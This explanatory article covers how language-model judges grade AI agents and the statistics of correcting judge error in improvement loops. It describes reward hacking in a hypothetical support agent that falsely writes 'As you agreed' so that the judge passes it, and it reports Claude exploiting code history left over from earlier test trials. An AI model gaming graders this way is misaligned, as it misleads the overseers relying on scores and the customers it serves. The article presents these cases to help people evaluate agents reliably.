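# Language models as judges of AI agents: scores, rationales, reliability and the improvement loop

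## How a language model grades an agent, and the loop built on its grades

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and changing things such as files, bookings or customer accounts. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and answer customers. A team that builds an agent needs to know how often it succeeds and whether a change to its instructions made it better or worse. Many teams hand much of this checking to a second language model, which reads a record of the agent's work and returns a score with a written reason. The second model is called a judge, and the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Teams report the judge's scores and use them to decide which changes to the agent to keep, so the judge's mistakes can affect the product.

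### The parts of an evaluation

Most of the vocabulary comes from software testing. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test case, with its input and its criteria for success. A trial is one attempt by the agent at that task. Model outputs vary from run to run, so teams usually run several trials per task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the world after the trial, and it can contradict the transcript. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

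The example used from here on is an invented online shop that runs a support agent. In one task, a customer played by another language model writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The kettle cost 38 dollars. The shop's policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days and requires the agent to state the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying. The agent can look up orders, fetch the policy and issue refunds. Each trial produces a transcript of about a dozen steps, and the outcome is the content of the shop's refund table when the trial ends.

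Two graders examine the trial. A few lines of code query the database and confirm that it holds one refund, for the right order and the right amount. A judge reads the transcript and applies a rubric, which is the written list of criteria for a good run. The shop's rubric has four:

1. The customer agreed to the amount before the agent issued the refund.
2. Everything the agent told the customer about the policy matches the policy text.
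3. The agent explained when and how the money would arrive.
4. The agent acknowledged the inconvenience.

The team must then combine the graders' results. Anthropic describes three ways to do this: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mixture of the two.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's instructions are ordinary prose. For the shop's first criterion they might read:

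```
You are grading a customer support agent. Read the policy and the
transcript, then grade ONE criterion.

Criterion: The customer agreed to the amount before the agent issued
the refund.

First write two or three sentences of reasoning that cite numbered
steps. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN on the last line. Use UNKNOWN
if the transcript does not contain enough evidence.

Policy: (text of the refund policy)
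Transcript: (numbered messages, tool calls and tool results)
```

The judge might return:

```
The agent found the order in step 4 and issued a refund of 38 dollars
in step 6. It first mentioned the amount in step 7, after the payment.
The customer had asked for a refund but had not agreed to a sum.
FAIL
```

The judge explains its score in a rationale before giving the verdict on the last line. A program reads only that line and adds the score to the totals. Developers read the rationale to find out what went wrong.

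This trial passes the database check because the database contains the correct refund. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same gap in the grading for *τ-bench*, their benchmark of simulated shop and airline customers. An agent can breach policy by issuing a return without the user's confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state.

Following Anthropic's advice, the prompt lets the judge answer "unknown" so that it doesn't have to invent a verdict when evidence is missing. Also on Anthropic's advice, the judge grades only one criterion per call. Asking for an explanation before the verdict is an older practice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did so in the standard prompts for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which asked for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format.

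### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

The prompt above uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades each piece of work alone. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. The shop could show the judge transcripts from the old and new versions of the agent side by side. Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced. They also note that pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many candidates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten versions of the agent make 45 pairs per task, while two versions make only one.

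Either format can include a reference answer, a correct solution that the judge compares with the agent's work. In the refund task, this could be a note giving the correct amount and the policy clause that applies. Zheng and colleagues tested reference answers on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, their GPT-4 judge accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers. GPT-4 could often solve the problem by itself, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date.

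Teams also have to choose between yes-or-no criteria and a numerical scale. The case for yes-or-no in hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) rests on experience with human annotators. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, they retreat to the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions, and a team needs more samples to detect a real difference. Language models show something similar. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found that on some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, dominated the scores, and that models mostly returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. Their remedy was to weight each possible score by the probability the model gave it:

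score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model puts 60% on 3, 30% on 4 and 10% on 5, the result is 3.5, whereas taking the most likely score would give 3. GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by asking it for a score 20 times.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), however, finds that human and model scores match most closely on a scale of 0 to 5. It measures the match with the intraclass correlation, which is higher when two graders give the same values, not merely when their scores rise and fall together. A numerical scale can therefore be the better choice for reproducing human ratings. For repairing an agent, separate yes-or-no criteria have a practical advantage, because a failed criterion shows what went wrong and a 6 out of 10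 does not. Using several criteria also allows partial credit, so an agent that meets three of the shop's four criteria scores above one that meets none.

### Code, judges and people

Code, judges and people differ in price and speed, and also in the evidence available to them.

| | Code check | Judge | Human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Above code, far below people | Highest, above all for experts |
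| Speed | Fast | Fast enough for thousands of runs | Slow |
| Same verdict on a rerun | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Evidence available | Database, files, test results, tool log | Whatever text the prompt supplies | The transcript, and anything else the person opens |
| Refund example | Is the right refund in the table? | Did the customer agree first? | Would we want a customer treated this way? |

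When code can check the result, the grade doesn't depend on opinion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites this as a strength of τ-bench, where the final database either matches the target or does not. But the target can be wrong or too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The same model first scored 42% on another benchmark, CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a check that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive setup.

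*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). The verdict ŷ depends only on the work under review (x), the supplied context such as the rubric (C), and what the model already knows. The judge has no access to database records, files or the results of running code unless someone pastes them in. If the agent writes "I have refunded you 38 dollars" and the transcript omits the tool's error message, the judge cannot tell that the refund failed. The survey also covers newer judges that query databases, open files or rerun code before deciding, and it finds uneven gains from this on the benchmarks it compares.

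Human graders remain the standard for the other two, but they take too long for routine use. Suppose the shop has 200 tasks, runs each three times, and grades every trial on four criteria. That is 200 × 3 × 4 = 2,400 judgments. At two minutes each, a person needs 80 hours, or two full working weeks, to grade each version of the agent. Even a suite of 50 tasks, the upper end of what Anthropic suggests starting with, needs 20 hours per version.

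Teams therefore reserve human reviewers for checking the judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) joins nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The guide does not formally cover agent evaluations, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The human verdicts in such a sample serve as reference labels, which testers treat as correct. Mechanical checks can also supply reference labels. Calibrating a judge means rewriting its instructions so that its verdicts better match human labels.

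Raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability when most runs pass. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of runs, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

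Using language models as graders became popular in 2023, after a few earlier experiments. Before then, automatic grading of free text mostly meant BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference written by a person. They work poorly when many different answers are good. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones, so they ran unit tests instead, which isn't possible for prose. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, which gives GPT-4 a written criterion, a list of steps and a form to fill in. On a standard set of news summaries, they measured an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.51 for G-Eval and about 0.17 to 0.21 for versions of ROUGE. The same year, Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions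 for chatbots, and reported that GPT-4's choices agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time. Both papers graded short texts produced without tools or a database.

### Several trials of one task

An agent that handles the kettle refund correctly three times out of four has a success rate of 75%. Whether that is good depends on what the shop needs, and two measures with confusingly similar names separate the cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k succeed. For three trials at 75% each:

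- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%
- pass^3 = 0.75³, or about 42%

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. A customer with a cracked kettle gets only one attempt, so pass^k is more useful to a shop that wants every customer treated properly.

In practice nobody knows the true rate of 75%, only that c of n recorded trials succeeded. Raising c/n to the power k gives a biased answer, so both measures count combinations. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials from n, the estimates for one task are:

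- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

There are 56 ways to pick three of eight trials, and if six of the trials succeeded, 20 of those picks contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is then 20/56, or 36%, a little below the 42% from the shortcut. Chen and colleagues gave the formula for pass@k, a metric from earlier work, and Yao and colleagues gave the formula for pass^k.

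Both measures are averages across tasks, so they hide how the failures are spread. An agent that always passes three quarters of its tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^3 of 75%, while one with a 75% chance of passing each task has a pass^3 of 42%. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single trials in the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the rate of eight successes in a row, was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been below 2%. The model must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which gives a developer reason to look at particular tasks before blaming general unreliability.

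### The improvement loop

With tasks and graders in place, a team can improve the agent by repeating six steps. The figures below continue the invented example.

1. Run the agent on all 200 tasks, three times each. Every trial should start from a clean environment. Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history that earlier trials had left behind.
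2. Grade the 600 trials with the database check and the judge. The first criterion, agreement before payment, fails in 90 of them.
3. Read a sample of the failures, transcript and rationale together. Of 20 that a developer reads, 16 show the agent paying as soon as it has found the order. In the other four the customer did agree, in words the judge missed, so the fault lies with the grader.
4. Change one thing. The developer adds a line to the agent's instructions: state the amount and wait for a yes. If the developer also switched to a newer model in the same round, nobody could tell which change had moved the score.
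5. Rerun the same tasks with the same graders. NAAIMES asks evaluators to hold rubrics and graders constant in any comparison, and to record what they changed in the protocol, why, and how the results moved. A correction to the judge therefore needs its own round, with the old transcripts graded again.
6. Keep the change or revert it. Failures on the first criterion drop from 90 to 30, but completed refunds drop too, from 560 to 545, because some simulated customers leave before answering. The team has to decide whether that exchange is worth it.

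The choice of tasks limits what the loop can improve. If every customer in the suite deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone passes every database check, so the suite should also include customers the agent should refuse. Many teams also keep a regression suite of tasks the agent already handles, and rerun it after each change to catch any the agent now fails.

A program called an optimizer, often itself a language model, can run the loop. It reads the failures, proposes changes to the agent and keeps those that score better. It can try hundreds of versions while a developer tries five, using the same tasks and the same judge for all of them. Some versions will score higher through luck or quirks of those 200 tasks. Teams therefore set aside a held-out set of tasks, which they use only to check the result of the improvement process.

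A held-out set offers little protection against flaws in the judge, because the same judge grades it. Suppose one version of the agent opens its final message with "As you agreed, I have refunded 38 dollars", whether or not the customer agreed to anything. If the judge takes that sentence as evidence of consent, scores on the first criterion rise on every task, including the held-out ones, and the optimizer keeps the change. This is reward hacking, in which the measured score rises but the agent does the intended task no better.

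## Theory: what a score from an imperfect judge can show

The agent that writes "As you agreed" gains points because the judge passes more of its bad runs. A judge can also fail good runs. Treating these two kinds of mistake separately shows how far a score can differ from the true value and when a team can correct the score.

### The observed pass rate

Let p be the true pass rate, meaning the share of runs that careful human graders would pass. The judge passes a share a of those good runs and fails a share b of the bad ones. Its own pass rate combines the good runs it accepts with the bad runs it misses:

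observed = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

A judge with a = 0.90 and b = 0.70 passes 0.54 + 0.12 = 66% of runs when 60% of them are good. If the agent improves until 70% are good, the judge passes 72%. The true gain of 10 points appears as 6, because each true point moves the observed rate by only a + b − 1 = 0.6 points. This multiplier, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

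Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two error rates to show that the bias changes direction. This judge's score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. An agent whose true rate rose from 60% to 90% would see its score rise only from 66% to 84%.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

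p = (observed + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

An observed 72% becomes (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 70%. In practice a team has to estimate a and b from runs that people have also graded, and this adds uncertainty. For n judged runs, with m₁ good and m₀ bad runs in the labeled sample, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b) / m₀ + p² × a(1 − a) / m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

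Judging more runs shrinks only the first term. With 2,000 judged runs and 100 labeled runs of each kind, the corrected estimate of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The raw score of 72% would have a margin of only 2 points, because that margin ignores the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

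The team could also ignore the judge and use only the 200 human labels. If the 200 runs were chosen at random, the margin would be about 6 points, smaller than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone. If a and b are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even when the true rate is 50%, the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

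### When a change to the agent changes the judge's errors

The correction assumes that a and b stay the same from one version of the agent to the next. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent's failures more persuasive but no rarer, so that b drops from 0.70 to 0.55.

| | True pass rate | a | b | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 66% |
| New version, real improvement | 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 72% |
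| New version, more persuasive failures | 60% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 72% |

The two new versions have the same score, so applying the old error rates corrects both to 70%, which is 10 points off for the second. Only new labels can distinguish them. With human labels on 100 bad runs from each version, the measured 15-point drop in b would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can increase the error in a judge's comparison of them. It compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. It came out 12.7 points behind in the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers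 and 0.09 on Gemma's. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mismatch in the judge's error rates between the two models.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, but a difference compatible with zero does not guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero and the models were nearly tied (a true gap of 0.3 points), yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Two versions of one support agent probably differ less than two unrelated models do, but an optimizer keeps any change that raises the judge's pass rate, including changes that lower b.

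Replacing the judge also changes a and b. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on the same answers, so old runs need regrading after a judge upgrade.

### What agreement and kappa leave out

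Published tests of judges often report agreement with people or Cohen's kappa instead of a and b. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 160 of 200 runs and agree on 170. Raw agreement is 85% and chance agreement is 68%, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

These figures come from 145 runs that the judge and the person both pass, 25 that both fail, 15 that only the judge passes and 15 that only the person passes. The judge therefore misses 15 of the 40 runs the person failed, which is more useful for a team looking for failures to know than either summary figure.

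Kappa also depends on the share of runs that are good. A judge that is right on 85% of good runs and 85% of bad runs has a kappa of 0.70 when half the runs are good, but 0.46 when nine in ten are. Once more than half the runs are good, further improvement in the agent lowers the kappa of an unchanged judge, while J stays at 0.70.

A judge with high agreement can still be biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can report a pass rate that is wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, one version of an agent could score 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, the scores are certain to rank two versions correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 30 points. This is the worst case, and versions of one agent will usually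 share much of the bias.

### Correcting a score with a small labeled sample

A team can skip a and b and measure the judge's average error directly. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 runs of one version and passes 72%. People then grade 100 of these runs, chosen at random. The judge passed 74 of the 100, and the people pass 65. The judge was 9 points too generous on the sample, so the team subtracts 9 points from the full score:

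corrected rate = 0.72 + (0.65 − 0.74) = 0.63

Prediction-powered inference combines many verdicts from the judge with a small number of reliable ones. It works for any pattern of judge errors, as long as the runs with reliable verdicts are a random sample of all the runs being evaluated.

The precision of the corrected rate depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If the judge passed 12 runs that people failed and failed 3 that people passed, the corrected rate has a margin of 7.6 points, compared with 9.3 points for the 100 human labels alone. The 2,000 judge verdicts therefore add about as much precision as 50 more human labels would. Agreement is again 85%, and kappa is about 0.65, higher than in the earlier example, even though the judge now overstates the pass rate by 9 points.

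Dorner and colleagues derive a limit on how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible weighting, adding a judge to a set of human labels is equivalent to having at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts. If the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at the task, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

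The limit of two doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing, which may be the case for some agent criteria. For example, deciding whether a customer agreed before step 6 is probably easier than handling the whole conversation.

This correction, too, applies only to the version on which people measured it. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.70, the judge's score is 6 points too high at a true rate of 60% but only 2 points too high at 70%. Subtracting the old 6 points from the new score of 72% would give 66% instead of 70%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason, since it stays correct when the true rate changes if a and b stay the same. Fiedler prefers a weighted form of prediction-powered inference with fresh labels for each model, because a and b often do change. Fresh labels are the safer choice for a loop that rewrites the agent, but they don't make up for a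 very poor judge. In the biology comparison, the weighted method identified the right winner but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### Why asking the judge again adds little

Grading each run several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce a judge's errors without human labels if those errors are random. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of passing any bad run, independently on each reading. A majority of three readings then passes 22% of bad runs, and a majority of five passes 16%. If the judge instead always passes the same 30% of bad runs, for instance those in which the agent claims the customer agreed, all five readings give the same wrong verdict on those runs, and 30% still pass.

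Real judges are much closer to the second case. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated when the same model judged an item repeatedly. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy went from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but it was a poor candidate for voting because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The results across all the single-model panels are stronger evidence. On LLMBar, predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 8 points, while predictions that included the correlation were off by less than 1.

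Panels of different models do better, though by less than their size suggests. The number of independent votes that K judges are worth is roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. With independent errors, that should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. A unanimous panel can therefore still be wrong, and its unanimity gives no hint of it.

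### Item response theory

Educational testing has a method for separating the quality of an answer from the quirks of the instrument that scores it. Item response theory assumes that each piece of work has a hidden quality θ, and models the chance of each score as a function of it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a version for rating scales, the graded response model:

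P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and α sets how sharply that chance rises with quality around that point. With α = 2 and β₄ = 0.5, a run of quality 0 has a 27% chance of scoring at least 4, and a run of quality 1 has a 73% chance. A more lenient judge has lower thresholds βₖ. A less discriminating judge has a smaller α, so good and bad runs receive more similar scores.

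Choi and colleagues gave each judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They fitted a separate α and set of thresholds to each version while holding the quality of each answer constant. The first check, prompt consistency, compares how widely quality varies among answers with the same score under each prompt, and differences of up to 10% are acceptable. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 0.7.

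None of the seven models passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the helpfulness of chatbot answers (0.08 and 0.84), while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed (0.30 and 0.67). More detailed grading instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised reliability modestly, but moving to a 7-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

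A judge that is reliable in this sense may still measure the wrong thing, because θ is estimated from the judge's own scores. When the models graded images, marginal reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but on some of the same tasks the correlation between their scores and human ratings was close to zero. Choi and colleagues therefore compare a judge's scores with human ratings only after the judge has passed the two consistency checks. The method gives a team grading an agent a cheap way to reject an unstable prompt before paying for human labels.

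### Comparing two versions

Even with a perfect judge, scores would vary by chance because the agents are tested on a limited number of tasks. Suppose the old and new agents each run once on 100 separately chosen tasks and pass about 70%. The standard error of each rate, its typical random error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The difference between the two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so a rise from 66% to 72% is well within that margin.

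Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference task by task. Suppose the new version passes 14 tasks that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed. The other 80 results are the same for both, so they don't help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 differing results would be equally likely to favor either one. By the exact McNemar test, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.12. The gain of 8 points has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the evidence is only suggestive. For a split of 15 to 5, the probability would be about 0.04.

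*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce the number of human labels needed. When two versions return the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so people need to label only the tasks on which the answers differ. A judge can help decide which of these to label first. As long as every differing task has some minimum chance of being selected, a biased judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the result. The method is likely to save more labels on narrow outputs, such as the amount refunded, than on whole support conversations, which are rarely identical.

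Repeating each task reduces noise only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, running two trials per task instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running four cuts it by half. More trials can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks remains a source of error. The shop's 600 trials, three on each of 200 tasks, are therefore not 600 independent observations. Under Miller's assumptions, treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 4.0 points instead of the correct 5.2.

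Near-duplicate tasks cause the same problem. Ten rewordings of the kettle complaint give far less information than ten unrelated tasks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Miller also calculates how large a difference a test can detect. With 198 questions, one trial per question and paired analysis, a true difference has to be about 13 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Running ten trials per question reduces this to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions, even when the answers have no random variation.

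All these calculations concern the judge's verdicts. If b has dropped from 0.70 to 0.55, the verdicts really do differ, so testing on more tasks only makes the false gain from 66% to 72% look more certain.

### Picking the best of many candidates

An optimizer that tries many versions and keeps the top scorer adds another error. Suppose it tests 20 candidates on 100 tasks each, all with a true pass rate of 70% and with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the optimizer reports about 78.5% for an agent no better than the other 19. Ordinary significance tests don't catch this error, because if each of 20 equal candidates has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

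Two things reduce the inflation in practice. Candidates usually run on the same tasks, so part of their error is shared and can't favor one over another. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the inflation in this example falls to about 6 points. Candidates may also truly differ, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, express the real share as:

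real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the candidates' true quality, and e is the part of the measurement error they don't share. If s is 3 points and e is 4.6, about 30% of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real.

The bias appears even when a loop tests one change at a time, because the loop keeps changes that scored well by chance. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes the agent worse by exactly one standard error. It still has a 16% chance of scoring better than the current version. When it does, the measured gain overstates the true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 4.4 points, a change that lowers the agent's true score by 4.4 points would, if accepted, enter the product with an average reported gain of about 2 points.

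In Hu and Tang's preregistered experiment, Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks with known answers. When the loop used 16 tasks to select instructions, the final scores on those tasks were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on other tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The experiment used no judge, so judge error can't explain the gap. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports a smaller effect in 12 optimizer runs on detecting toxic text in several languages. Across these runs, the best stored prompt seemed 2.1 points better than the one the optimizer returned, but the gain disappeared after allowing for the selection, leaving a difference of −0.1 points.

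### Why a held-out set works, and how it wears out

A held-out set removes selection inflation because its tasks had no influence on the choice. The winner may have been lucky on the 100 tasks used to select it, but that luck doesn't carry over to 100 fresh ones. On average, its held-out score therefore equals its true pass rate, as measured by the same judge. This holds only for the first use, because once the team adjusts the agent in response to the held-out score, the new version depends on the held-out tasks too.

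Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to show how reusing held-out records can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no rule could be expected to predict the labels of new records more than 50% of the time. They selected attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the held-out records. It scored over 63% because those same records had helped choose the attributes.

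Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that limits how much each query reveals about the held-out data. It compares a candidate's training and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops returning scores. On the same random data, this prevented the false result.

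The method needs far more data than most agent teams have. Even with 10,000 held-out records, Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires. With 200 tasks, keeping some unused until the loop has finished is more practical. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, although any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

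## Comparisons of judges with human graders

The corrections described above need human verdicts on a team's own runs. Researchers have also collected human verdicts on a larger scale to measure how closely judges match people in general. Several people and a judge grade the same outputs, and the researchers count how often the verdicts agree. The result depends on which outputs they include, how they treat ties, and whether they compare the judge with one person or with the average of several. The studies below used short texts, not full agent transcripts, so their figures may not carry over to agents.

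### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

In the 2023 MT-Bench comparison, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from six chatbots. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen graders pick the same answer on a random question. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

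These figures leave out ties, including cases in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. This removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, agreement was much lower, at 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, while random guessing among three options would give 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

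Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. A team comparing two versions of the same agent will usually see agreement near the lower end of that range.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct answers) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They measured the judges' agreement with the labels on all three benchmarks. They also repeated many of the comparisons three to five times and swapped the order of the answers, for a total of about 541,000 judgments.

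On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that explains only part of it. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77, not the reported 0.51.

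Ties probably explain the rest of the difference, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties and kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all comparisons, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. Better models seem to have improved agreement with these labels only slightly.

The results for five of the judges show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

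| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

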